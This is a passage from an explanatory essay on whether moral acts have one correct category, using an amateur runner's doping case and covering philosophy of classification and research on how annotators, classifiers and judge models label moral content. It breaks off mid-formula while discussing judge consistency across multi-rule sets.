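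The remedy would be to ask participants for the memberships too. Over and Greenberg's instructions to the AI models suggest how to word such questions. For abuse of power, they told the models to give a score of zero to a person who poisons a rich neighbour's pet out of spite, because the poisoner has no power over the neighbour, even though the act is extremely immoral. This separates the question of category from how wrong the act is. Asking every participant about 15 principles in 130 scenarios would take 1,950 answers each, which is probably too many for a survey. A league committee could answer for one act and a handful of categories in a few minutes.

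## Is there one right category for an act?

Suppose the league's assistant finds that two officials disagree only about which category the doping belongs to. One thinks it was unfair but not impure, and the other thinks the reverse. The assistant still doesn't know whether either of them is wrong. Quintilian's accuser and accused each assumed that "sacrilege" had a correct boundary and that the other man had misplaced it. Philosophers and psychologists have given several accounts of what could make such a boundary correct, and on some of them neither man has to be mistaken.

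### One category underneath the others

According to dyadic morality, every wrong is a harm of some sort, and impurity is just one way of being harmful. If so, the officials have no real choice of category to make. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defended this view in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* (2015), a post on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They think people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template of harm, much as they identify a bird by comparing it with a typical bird. Nearly everyone condemns murder at once because it fits the template closely, but people disagree about masturbation because it fits only loosely.

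Schein and Gray call their position "harm pluralism", which allows as many kinds of perceived harm as there are kinds of immorality. In their example, supporters of gay marriage want to prevent people from being denied the person they love, and some opponents sincerely want to prevent people from burning forever in a pit of fire.

Another argument for reduction is that researchers use "purity" to mean many different things. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed three decades of research and found about nine understandings of the word, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that researchers have in effect defined purity as anything other than obvious harm to another person. A category defined that way will include things that have little in common.

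DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff (2023), in *Purity is still a problem*, propose that the jumble consists of "abstract harms", acts that some people but not others believe cause suffering indirectly. People can arrive at such a belief by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. One person who catches as many fish as possible may do no damage, but the oceans would collapse if everyone did. A league member might object to one useless dose of a banned substance on the same grounds.

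Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto replied on the SPSP blog. They compared dyadic morality to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose engines behaved differently during emissions tests. They said that Gray and his colleagues claim in theoretical passages that all morality reduces to harm, but test in their experiments only whether harm is "central", meaning more important, frequent or accessible than other concerns. The other concerns still explained a substantial part of people's judgements, and harm repeatedly failed to account for fairness in particular.

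Haidt, Graham and Ditto also complained that "harm" had grown to include any personal, group, institutional or spiritual offence. If disrespect is harm to authority and impurity is harm to the soul, it's hard to imagine a moral judgement that would count against the theory. That broad definition still leaves unexplained why liberals and conservatives see harm in different things.

Some of the dispute was about method. Schein and Gray had reported significant differences between liberals and conservatives in only 12% of their analyses, which they took as evidence of a shared template. Their critics pointed out that the samples had only 79 to 111 people and that the researchers had counted moderates as conservatives, both of which make a real difference harder to detect. The critics accepted that judgements of harm are more common than other moral judgements, at least in Western cultures, and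 that people tend to fill in a victim when none is obvious.

A defender of dyadic morality can say that the theory is about perceived harm, so researchers can test it by asking people whether they see harm in an act. If people condemned acts in which they saw no harm, that would count against the theory. Haidt, Koller and Dias seemed to have found such people in their 1993 interviews about eating the family dog. *Haidt et al.’s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* argues that they hadn't, because the interviewers had in mind only harm between individuals, not harm to God or to the community. The interviewers also asked participants to imagine watching each act and to say whether it would bother them. Participants who were bothered might count their own distress as a harm.

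This is a fair criticism of the 1993 study, but it strengthens the complaint about stretching. If a judge's own distress can count as the harm, anyone who minds an act enough to condemn it is already a victim, and no experiment could refute the theory. The theory is testable only if people can deny that an act was harmful and still condemn it. The evidence for that version is mixed. Perceived harm accounted for much of the condemnation in Schein and colleagues' studies of disgust, but predicted it poorly in the studies of suicide. Harm probably plays a larger part in judgements of impurity than early researchers assumed, but nobody has shown that it fully explains them.

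If the reduction did succeed, the league should ask whom the doping harmed instead of whether it was unfair or impure. Members could be mistaken about the harm. Someone who believes that the substance damaged the runner's soul is wrong if there was no such damage. But dyadic morality is an account of how people judge. It doesn't establish whose perceptions of harm are accurate, or imply that only real harm makes an act wrong. The league would have to defend that last claim separately, as a claim in ethics.

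### Categories that cut across each other

Perhaps both officials are right. Scientists are used to putting one thing in several categories, and some philosophers of science think no single set of categories has to be the correct one.

Two categories crosscut when they overlap but neither contains the other. In *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, Khalidi (1998) opposes the claim of some philosophers that natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in the world whether or not anyone has named them, never crosscut. On their view, any two natural kinds are either separate or one inside the other. Atoms are a counterexample, and Khalidi's later book *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* shows how classifications by atomic number and by mass crosscut. Carbon-14 belongs with carbon-12 because both have six protons, but it belongs with nitrogen-14 because both have fourteen particles in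 the nucleus. The first grouping is useful for predicting its chemical reactions and the second for working out its weight, so it would be odd to ask which of the two it really belongs to.

Dupré makes a similar case about everyday words in *Are Whales Fish?*. He argues that scientists' discovery that whales are mammals did not show, as most people think, that whales aren't fish, because it left open whether some mammals are fish. "Fish" isn't a proper biological group, since a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. It is an old word for creatures that live in water, and people who once called whales fish were not making an error. Dupré accepts that whales are not fish now, but only because educated speakers no longer call them fish.

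People often place one act in several moral categories and see no need to choose between them. Gray and colleagues note that psychologists who follow Richard Shweder treat his three ethics as themes that can coexist. For example, one person may condemn gay marriage on the grounds that it violates God's will, destroys the fabric of society and hurts children.

The comparison with whales and atoms has limits, though. A chemist never has to combine carbon-14's two classifications into a single verdict, but the league has to choose one response, and it could accept both labels and still not know which response to choose.

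The other, more serious difference is that one side may deny that the feature the other side cites exists at all. In the argument about whales, everyone agrees that some animals live in water and that some suckle their young, so each side can see the feature the other has in mind. But someone who doesn't believe in defilement thinks there is none in the doping for the purity-minded members to notice. Similarly, a woman might meet all of a village's clear criteria for being a witch and still not be one, because witches don't exist.

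A pluralist needn't accept every category that people use. Dupré thinks that onions may be a real class of organisms, even though biologists have no use for it, because objective facts presumably make certain plants good for flavouring stews. We can likewise ask what impure acts have in common. Kollareth and colleagues found that acts involving dirt and acts involving the soul provoke different reactions, which suggests at least two categories. But a shared reaction shows only that a category is psychologically real, not that the acts in it are wrong.

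The comparison works best for moral categories that are tied to facts anyone can check. Khalidi lists child abuse among the kinds that people recognize, alongside protons, stars and cancer cells. Researchers can study its causes and effects, but calling something child abuse also condemns it. "Gaining an advantage by breaking a rule" is a category of this sort. "Defiling the sport" is harder to defend this way, at least until someone says what the defilement is.

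Each official may be right about how to classify the runner's doping but wrong to rule out other categories, since it could be both a failure to share a burden and a breach of bodily purity. People can still make mistakes within a classification scheme. For example, a league member who uses the narrow definition of fairness and says that the runner gained an advantage is wrong. But if two schemes both pick out something real, preferring one of them is not a mistake.

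### Acts under a description

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that an act has many true descriptions and the person doing it may know only some of them. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. He saws the plank intentionally, but he doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank. If people judge an act only under a description, they need to know which description to use before they can say what kind of wrong it was.

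Anscombe used this point to criticize Immanuel Kant in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that they could will everyone to follow, and he thought lying fails this test. Anscombe objected that Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him that a lie could be described as anything else. A lie told to save a friend from a murderer is also an attempt to save a friend, and a maxim about saving friends might pass. She concluded that the test is useless without some rule about which descriptions are relevant.

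In the runner's case, the result depends on how the maxim is stated, and two different maxims fit what the runner did. One is "I will take banned substances when I feel like it." If every runner followed it, there would effectively be no ban. The other is "I will take this particular substance, which does nothing, before a minor race on a wet Tuesday." Everyone could follow that maxim and hardly anything would change.

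Onora O'Neill, who defended Kant's test in *Acting on Principle* (1975), answered that a maxim is the principle on which a person actually acts, so judges must use the description that guided that person rather than pick their own. In a later essay, "Consistency in Action", she separated maxims from the detailed intentions that carry them out. Someone whose maxim is to make a visitor welcome may offer coffee and ask whether the visitor takes milk, but the milk isn't part of the maxim. Similarly, the wet Tuesday isn't part of the runner's maxim if the runner would have done the same on a dry Wednesday.

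The runner never expected the substance to help, so the maxim can't have been about gaining an advantage. It was probably closer to "I will ignore a rule that binds everyone here when I think breaking it makes no difference." If every runner did that, the ban would bind only the people who believed it mattered. O'Neill's approach therefore seems to favour the wider complaint of unfairness, about shirking a shared burden, over the narrow one about competitive advantage.

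The test works better for a runner deciding what to do than for a committee judging afterwards. The committee can't observe the runner's maxim, and the runner may be deceiving themselves about it. The test may also miss what is wrong with the behaviour of someone who is morally blind. For example, a man who humiliates his staff without ever thinking of it as humiliation has no maxim about humiliating anyone.

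Barbara Herman argued in *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, first published as an essay in 1985, that people need some moral knowledge before they can use Kant's test. They learn, usually as children, what she called rules of moral salience, which are rules for recognizing the features of a situation that call for moral attention. The rules are not duties themselves. Someone who has learned them will notice that a remark would humiliate a colleague, and will then ask whether the humiliation could be justified. On this account, the relevant description of an act is the one a person with good rules of salience would notice, whether or not the agent noticed it.

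Anscombe could fairly ask where the good rules come from. A child who grows up in a running club that reveres clean bodies will learn to notice impurity, while a child from another club may learn to notice only lost places. Herman answers that the rules are themselves open to criticism, because they are meant to help people recognize one another as persons whose rational agency deserves respect. If a community's rules hide some people's humiliation, they are bad rules, however sincerely its members follow them.

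That standard doesn't automatically exclude purity. Kant thought that people who stupefy themselves with drink violate a duty to themselves. A member who says that the runner defiled the body could try to restate the complaint as a failure of self-respect, but it would not be easy to explain how taking a harmless and useless substance showed one. A complaint that the runner defiled the sport would be even harder to restate, because a sport isn't a person.

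O'Neill's and Herman's accounts both allow for mistakes about the category, but of different kinds. For O'Neill, an official who calls the doping an attempt to gain an advantage is wrong about the runner's principle. For Herman, the runner and the whole committee could all be wrong if none of them noticed the feature that mattered.

### What the classification is for

Another approach is to ask why anyone wants to know the category. In the essay *Disguised Queries* (2008), on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a factory whose workers sort "bleggs", which are blue, furry and egg-shaped, from "rubes", which are red, smooth and cubic. The workers sort them for the metal inside. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, while the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes normally do. Nearly all bleggs glow in the dark, including those that contain palladium.

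Suppose a worker finds an ordinary-looking blegg that contains palladium. It should go in the rube bin, because the factory needs its palladium. But if the worker wants to know whether it will glow in the dark, it probably will, like other bleggs. Once the worker knows both things, there is nothing left to find out about whether it is "really" a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that the question "Is this object a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions.

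The question "Was it cheating?" may work in the same way. An official might ask it to find out whether to correct the race results, whether the runner is likely to break other rules, or whether the league should punish someone to deter others. The runner's act may resemble ordinary cheating for one of these purposes and not for another. No result needs correcting, but the runner was willing to ignore a known ban.

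The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *The Categories Were Made for Man* (2014; audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). He argues that the ancient Hebrews weren't wrong to call a whale a fish, and wouldn't have been wrong even if they had known its genome. If King Solomon had had one ministry for sea creatures and another for land animals, the first would have been the right one to deal with whales, whatever the whales' ancestry, because its staff knew about ships. Dupré mentions a real dispute, a nineteenth-century New York trial in which the jury decided that a tax on fish oil covered whale oil, although a leading naturalist had testified that whales aren't fish.

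If categories are tools, people who seem to be arguing about what an act was may be arguing about which category to use. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this "metalinguistic negotiation". In one example, callers to a sports radio station argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. They all know how fast he ran and what he won. One caller uses "athlete" for animals as well as people, and the other uses it only for people, so each says something true in their own sense of the word. They still disagree, because each is also pressing the other to use the word their way.

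Arguments about what a word means can be worth having. Suppose one person says waterboarding is torture, using the United Nations definition, which covers severe suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. Another says it isn't, using a former US Justice Department definition that required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. Each is right by their own definition. But the word "torture" carries legal and moral weight, so the outcome of the argument affects what happens to prisoners.

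On this view, the league's officials are negotiating over the words "cheating" and "defilement". They would probably object that they are arguing about the runner, not vocabulary. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can argue about one question because they care about another. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. The officials may argue about a word because they disagree about how the league should treat dopers.

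Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards. In their view, people negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of the social role it already has. The purity-minded official would surely argue in the other direction, that the league should use a strong word because of what the runner did. If that is right, the official's reasons for the word are reasons about the act, and negotiating over the word can't replace an argument about those reasons.

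### Better and worse boundaries

Zack M. Davis argues in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that some category boundaries are better than others, regardless of whom they suit. A category is useful because it lets people infer things they haven't observed. Someone who hears that dolphins are water-dwellers can correctly predict fins and a streamlined shape, but would be wrong to predict that dolphins lay eggs because 97% of known fish species do. Which features occur together doesn't depend on people's values, though their values may determine which features they want to predict.

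Davis uses job titles to show how a bad boundary loses information. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, while one-third have high pay and a grand title. Anyone who hears the title can infer the pay with certainty. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and here it is 0.918 bits, which is all the uncertainty about pay. Now suppose employers give grand titles to half of the badly paid workers. The mutual information falls to about 0.25 bits, so people can infer much less about pay from a title, even though nobody has lied about anyone's pay.

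The word "cheat" could also become less informative. A league that uses it only for runners who tried to gain an advantage warns other clubs about a particular kind of behaviour. If the league also uses it for everyone with a trace of a banned substance, including the victim of a contaminated supplement, other clubs will learn less from hearing it.

Davis also distinguishes between leaving mountains off a political map, which suits the map's purpose, and leaving Everest off a geographical one because a relative died there, which defeats it. An official who says that the doping "wasn't really cheating" because the runner is a friend is making the second kind of choice. The objection therefore doesn't refute the idea that categories are tools, but it adds that a category can serve its purpose badly. *Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others*, a reader's response to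 Alexander's essay, gives an example from astronomy. One old system tracked nine moving points in the sky: the Sun, the Moon, five planets and the two places where the Moon's orbit crosses the Sun's path. The last two were useful for predicting eclipses, but grouping them with the planets made it harder to find the kind of underlying explanation that Kepler found.

Moral categories are used for more than prediction, however. When the league calls something cheating, it also decides how to respond, and a category can predict behaviour very well without justifying any particular penalty.

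A related mistake is to condemn an unusual member of a category for features that only the typical members have. Scott Alexander named this the noncentral fallacy in 2012 and called it the worst argument in the world, as *The central fallacy* recounts. One of his examples is "taxation is theft". The claim is true if theft means taking people's money regardless of their consent. But the word "theft" brings to mind a burglar, and taxation differs from burglary in ways that matter, such as paying for hospitals. Anyone who objects to taxation because it is theft needs to show that it shares the features that make burglary wrong.

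"Doper" can mislead in the same way. It suggests a professional who secretly took a powerful drug and cheated rivals out of medals. The amateur runner fits the definition by having taken the substance, but none of the rest applies. An assistant that applied the usual penalty for "doping" to the runner would be relying on features the case lacks.

There are two decent replies. *Defending the non-central fallacy* suggests that a label may be shorthand for a principle. Someone who calls animal farming "cruelty" may believe that involuntary suffering is bad no matter who experiences it, and may have thought carefully about whether that principle covers animals. The other reply came from a commenter on the original post, which Alexander wrote under the pseudonym Yvain. The commenter noticed that the features Alexander treats as relevant are all kinds of harm, whereas someone who thinks in terms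 of sanctity might treat the category itself as the relevant feature. If people believe that murder is wrong simply because it is murder, pointing out that a particular murder lacked the usual bad effects won't persuade them.

Another commenter answered that if people chose categories to condemn for no further reason, it would be a suspicious coincidence that nearly all the categories they chose contain acts that are often harmful. This is persuasive about murder and theft but less so about purity, where people have condemned a widow for eating fish or someone for cutting up a flag, and where the two sides dispute the harm itself. So the purity-minded official isn't necessarily committing a fallacy by treating a useless dose like any other, but should explain to the league why the substance matters regardless of its effects.

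If categories are tools, people can be wrong about the facts a category is supposed to track, or draw a boundary that doesn't serve the category's purpose, but no category is right or wrong apart from a purpose. This view helps the assistant when everyone agrees on what the league wants to know. It helps less with the runner, because the officials also disagree about what the ban is for. Asking what the classification is for then leads back to the original disagreement, though in a form the league could at least discuss openly.

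## How do AI systems sort acts today, and how stable is the sorting?

An assistant that has to tag the doping report will produce a tag at once, even if officials are still arguing about what the ban is for. The tag may come from a classifier trained on people's labels, a general language model given only the category names, or a judge model applying written rules. Researchers have tested all three. Besides the act itself, the tag often depends on whose labels the system was trained on, or on which other categories and rules it was given at the same time.

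### How annotators label text

Most moral classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. Annotators who use moral foundations theory usually mark each text for the virtue or vice of each foundation, such as care or harm, or mark it as non-moral.

Texts often fit more than one category. For *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), three trained students labelled 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. The paper includes a coding guide that allows overlapping labels. According to the guide, coders generally agree that a text is moral but are less consistent about which category dominates, so it recommends a separate yes-or-no answer for each category.

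One of the guide's hard cases is a post that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". If the writer is a secular liberal, the complaint is probably about women's rights and belongs under fairness. If the writer is a conservative Christian, it is probably about abortion itself and belongs under purity. Annotators rarely know who wrote a post, so the guide tells them to rely mainly on its explicit content, which in this case doesn't favour either category.

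The guide also warns against training annotators until they stop disagreeing, because this only hides the disagreement. Cao and colleagues did not entirely follow that advice. Their annotators discussed disputed posts until they reached a consensus, and where a post had several labels, the team kept only the most significant ones. Agreement still varied greatly by topic, from a kappa of 0.92 for posts about protecting animals to 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods (0 is agreement no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Anyone who trains a classifier on the finished labels can't tell which posts the annotators disagreed about.

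These labels describe the value a text expresses, which may not match the category of the act it discusses. An annotator would probably label "keep our sport clean" as purity even if the annotator thought the runner hadn't defiled anything. A classifier trained on such labels learns to recognize the value a writer appeals to. If the league ran one on a committee member's complaint, the league would learn more about the member's values than about what kind of act the runner committed.

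Annotators' experience also affects whether they think a text makes a moral appeal at all. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people used the same detailed instructions to judge whether each of 150 texts was moralizing. Two students with a few months' experience labeled 23–24% of the texts as moralizing, while three researchers who had spent over a year on the project averaged 38%. Language models labeled 59% as moralizing. In the corpus itself, 73 of the texts (49%) are labeled as moralizing. The project's definition is broader than the everyday one, and the people who had known it longest applied it more widely. A system that copies the experts will therefore find more moralizing than an ordinary reader would.

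### Modelling each annotator

Developers usually combine several annotators' labels into one per text, often by majority vote, and train a classifier on the result. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) instead trained a classifier to predict each annotator's own labels. They used 35,108 tweets labelled by 23 trained annotators, with three or four labelling most tweets.

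They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the texts a classifier puts in a category that really carry that label. Recall is the share of the texts carrying the label that the classifier finds. If P is precision and R is recall, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose annotators label 12 messages as purity and a classifier labels 10, 6 of which the annotators also labeled. Precision is 0.6 (6 of 10), recall is 0.5 (6 of 12) and F1 is about 0.55. Accuracy would be misleading because only about 9% of the annotations in Ren and colleagues' data mark a tweet as expressing purity or its opposite. A classifier that never used the category would be right about 91% of the time, but its recall would be zero.

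Ren and colleagues first trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, to make the same prediction for every annotator. They then gave each annotator a separate set of weights, which adjust the model's predictions to how that person tends to label tweets. The average F1 score rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100.

| Foundation | F1, same prediction for everyone | F1, each annotator modelled | Gain on virtue and vice labels alone |
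|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 71.3 | 19.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 72.9 | 19.3 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 70.0 | 11.4 |
| Care | 67.4 | 75.1 | 10.4 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 74.9 | 6.8 |

The F1 scores in the table average the results for three possible labels: virtue, vice and absent. The last column leaves out "absent", which even the ordinary classifier predicted well.

The annotators agreed least about authority, loyalty and purity, and modelling each annotator individually helped most with authority and purity. People seem to have steady labelling habits that differ by category, since no model could have learned to predict their disagreements if these had been careless slips. For example, two annotators who saw similar tweets both leaned towards marking harm, but one was reluctant to mark fairness and the other marked it readily.

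These habits may not be moral outlooks. A simpler version of the model, with only three learned numbers per annotator for how readily they used each label, reached 66.8. Using each annotator's label frequencies instead worked about as well. Two people could share an idea of purity but differ in how strong a hint they need before they mark it. Some annotators also had no tweets in common, so the annotator's identity may give the model a clue about the topic. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or backgrounds, which might have explained the differences.

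The model predicted individuals better, but when Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the full version matched the pooled human labels less well than the ordinary classifier did. The full version had to guess how annotators would label topics they had never seen. A league that wants one tag per report would therefore gain little from averaging simulated annotators this way.

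### Why curated acts produce more agreement

People can also agree closely when they classify acts. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models judge a person who has done more than one thing. Three annotators independently chose the main moral foundation for each of the study's 229 short acts, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.895.

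Alpha compares the disagreement among annotators with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Here, pairs of annotators chose different foundations in 54 of 687 comparisons (7.9%), about a tenth of the disagreement expected by chance.

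Yet the benchmark's original labels matched the annotators' majority choice for only 198 acts and differed for the other 31. Difficult acts explain only part of this, because 20 of the 202 acts for which all three annotators chose the same foundation had a different label in the benchmark.

Differences in how acts are sorted can affect conclusions about AI systems. Zhang and colleagues had ten models choose which of two people was morally better, then averaged the resulting ratings by moral foundation. Acts labelled as sanctity had the lowest average in every model. Moving a few especially good or bad acts to another foundation would change those averages, even though the models' choices would be the same.

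These annotators agreed more than the Twitter annotators did for several reasons. Of the 229 acts, 94 came from the standard moral foundations scenarios, whose developers had already discarded the acts that most divided raters. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote every act to begin "A person who", so annotators knew what the person did and didn't have to guess a stranger's meaning from a tweet. The annotators had to name one main foundation and record any ambiguity separately, which at least one of them did for 15 acts. Someone who thought an act both unfair and disloyal, but put unfairness first, would count as agreeing with anyone else who put unfairness first. The Twitter annotators could also leave a category out, so they could disagree about how much evidence a label needs.

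The high alpha is good evidence that people can apply the five foundations consistently to acts chosen to fit those foundations. It is much weaker evidence that they would classify the runner's case consistently, since that case probably would not have been selected. A classifier could do very well on these 229 acts and still be erratic on cases like the runner's.

### General language models as classifiers

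A developer can skip the training and ask a general language model to apply the categories. *MoVa* tested this with 16 labelled datasets from four schemes: moral foundations theory, morality-as-cooperation, Schwartz's values, and the philosopher Bernard Gert's "common morality", a list of ten rules such as "do not deceive" and "do your duty". The tests mostly used models from 2024, which are well behind today's.

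The form of the request made a large difference. When the researchers asked about one moral foundation at a time, F1 against human annotators' labels on a set of Reddit comments was 0.21 for authority and 0.14 for sanctity. When they asked about all five foundations at once, the scores rose to 0.43 and 0.38. Asking about one foundation but including the model's answers for the other four helped about as much. The model's answer about sanctity therefore depended on whether the prompt also covered harm and fairness. The improvement is a good practical reason to ask about all five together, though the scores were still low.

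Some of the remaining differences between the model and the annotators look like ordinary disputes about whether an act belongs in a category. In one scenario, someone promises to take care of a grandfather's dog, turns out to be allergic and finds the dog a new home. The annotators counted this as a breach of "do your duty", but the model did not. The annotators seem right if the promise was to keep the dog, but the model seems right if the promise was to make sure that somebody looked after it.

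For morality-as-cooperation, the researchers also had to decide how high a probability should count as membership in a category. Most of the seven categories were rare in the data, so they set the cut-off at the top 5% of the model's probabilities. This is a reasonable way to match rare labels, but it fixes in advance that about 5% of texts will fall into a category, whatever their content.

The researchers then applied the classifier to the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these schemes. It assigned more than one category to 4 of 30 items for moral foundations theory, 12 of 42 for morality-as-cooperation and 17 of 40 for Schwartz's values. One item meant to measure fairness is about what should matter most "when the government makes laws", and the classifier gave it a probability of 1.00 for fairness and 0.99 for authority. Respondents may therefore be reacting partly to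 the mention of government. The researchers could reword such items to remove the second category, but rewording would not resolve a dispute over an act such as the runner's.

*MoVa* advises against relying on the labels for individual texts without further checks, because the results are more reliable in aggregate. This advice applies to a league committee using the labels to decide a single case.

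### Do models label better than people?

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three language models with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the texts that belonged to a moral category, while people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly included 16.1% of the texts that didn't belong, compared with 10.1% for people.

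Calculating these rates requires a true label for each text, and the annotators disagreed. Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels with a statistical model in which every text has one correct answer and each annotator makes errors at a characteristic rate. If z is the correct answer and yⱼ is the label from annotator j, then

Pr(z = k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ Pr(yⱼ | z = k)

where πₖ is how common answer k is. Imagine that 10% of texts involve purity, and that each annotator catches 47% of those and wrongly marks 10% of the rest, which is close to the human averages. If two of three annotators mark a text as purity, the probability that it belongs there is about 59%. If only one does, it is about 15%.

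This makes sense if the annotators are all looking for the same thing and some of them miss it. But under this method, an annotator with an unusually broad idea of purity will seem to make many false positives, and one with a narrow idea will seem to miss a lot. Ren and colleagues studied the same tweets and treated the annotators' disagreements as differences in perspective. The error rates can't show which treatment is right, but they do show that the models match an estimated consensus better than most individual annotators do, which is useful to anyone who wants the consensus.

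The choice of standard also affects which errors the models seem to make. In earlier work, Skorski and Landowska counted a text as belonging to a category if even one annotator had marked it, and by that standard the models missed more than expected.

Their newer study looked at posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and an independent expert sided with the models in most cases. One post complains about a therapist who told a client's secrets to a friend. No annotator had marked any foundation, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five, including sanctity, on the grounds that the writer treated confidentiality as sacred. A classifier that marks every category doesn't help decide which kind of wrong the writer had in mind, even if every label is defensible. If it marked the runner's doping as both unfair and impure, each official could cite the result to support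 their own classification.

### Moral categories inside the models

A model might attach moral labels to words without having stable categories behind them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* by examining the activations of 14 models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each moral foundation, they averaged the activations for scenarios that illustrate it, subtracted the average for other scenarios and treated the difference as a direction. They then checked whether the activations for Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation lay further along the direction.

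All seven models that had completed only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had a distinct direction in their activations for each of the five moral foundations. Ordinary text therefore seems to be enough for a model to pick up the distinctions. Later training altered them in ways that varied by developer. It made care more distinct in one of Meta's Llama models, but made all five foundations less distinct in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Pushing a model's activations along a foundation's direction also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire steadily towards that foundation in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

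These results seem to give less support than Yu and colleagues claim for the view that morality has several distinct foundations rather than being based on harm alone. They built the directions from scenarios already sorted into five foundations, and tested them on posts with a single high-confidence label. A model could learn to tell the five groups apart even if people see some harm in every group. The separation was also weak in places, where a labelled post outscored a comparison post little more than 55% of the time (50% would be chance).

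The selection of posts matters even more for the runner, because the researchers kept only posts with one clear label and left out those that people had placed in two categories or argued about. The results are decent evidence that models have fairly stable categories for clear examples, but they don't show what happens inside a model when an act could be either unfair or impure.

### Judge models and the meaning of a rule

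Many AI systems work from written rules rather than a list of value categories, and a judge model decides whether a response breaks those rules. Developers also use these verdicts to train other models, so the judge's interpretation of a rule can shape how another system behaves.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave five judge models 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. The judges decided whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for some of these, in more than 85%. One rule in the latter group requires a response to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and another requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

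Judges could disagree because an answer about repairing a bicycle, for example, doesn't obviously show a desire for humanity's benefit or the lack of one. A judge has to decide how the rule applies to answers that its author probably never considered.

He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of judges giving each answer. Entropy is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly between two answers. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

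They first tried to reduce the disagreement by telling the judges how to read a rule. They wrote 12 strategies based on legal practice, including a narrow reading that keeps to the wording and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules. Judges with no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

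If the ban in the runner's case exists to stop unfair advantages, its purpose covers fewer runners than its wording does, as in Aristotle's example of the man wearing a ring. An assistant told to read the ban both broadly and according to its purpose would then have conflicting instructions.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected the ones that produced the least disagreement when a single judge model applied all 12 strategies in turn. Average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 for a rule about threats to humanity and from 0.265 to 0.027 for a rule about torture and cruelty.

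The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, while the new one only forbids a response to "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the answer about bicycle repair clearly satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, so some of the agreement probably arises because the new rule requires less. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

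A league could similarly replace "unfair conduct" in its rules with "taking a listed substance". Its officials would then agree that the runner broke the rule, but the rule would no longer mention fairness, and they would still have to choose a penalty.

### One rule among many

The study by He and colleagues tested rules one at a time, but a real assistant usually has a long list. Several of the same researchers addressed this in a later study, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), which tested six judge models on 500 exchanges between users and AI systems. It used 57 rules simplified from the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. It tested the models with each rule by itself and also with the complete list.

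In one exchange, a user asks whether it is safe to give melatonin, a sleep aid, to a 10-year-old. The AI system replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the judges, found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice. When it was given the full list of rules, including that one, it found no violations.

To measure such conflicts, Liao and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. They assumed that breaking any one rule means breaking the ruleset. The verdict on the ruleset C should therefore equal the highest verdict on any single rule c in it. A judge is inconsistent about a scenario s when

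Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s)

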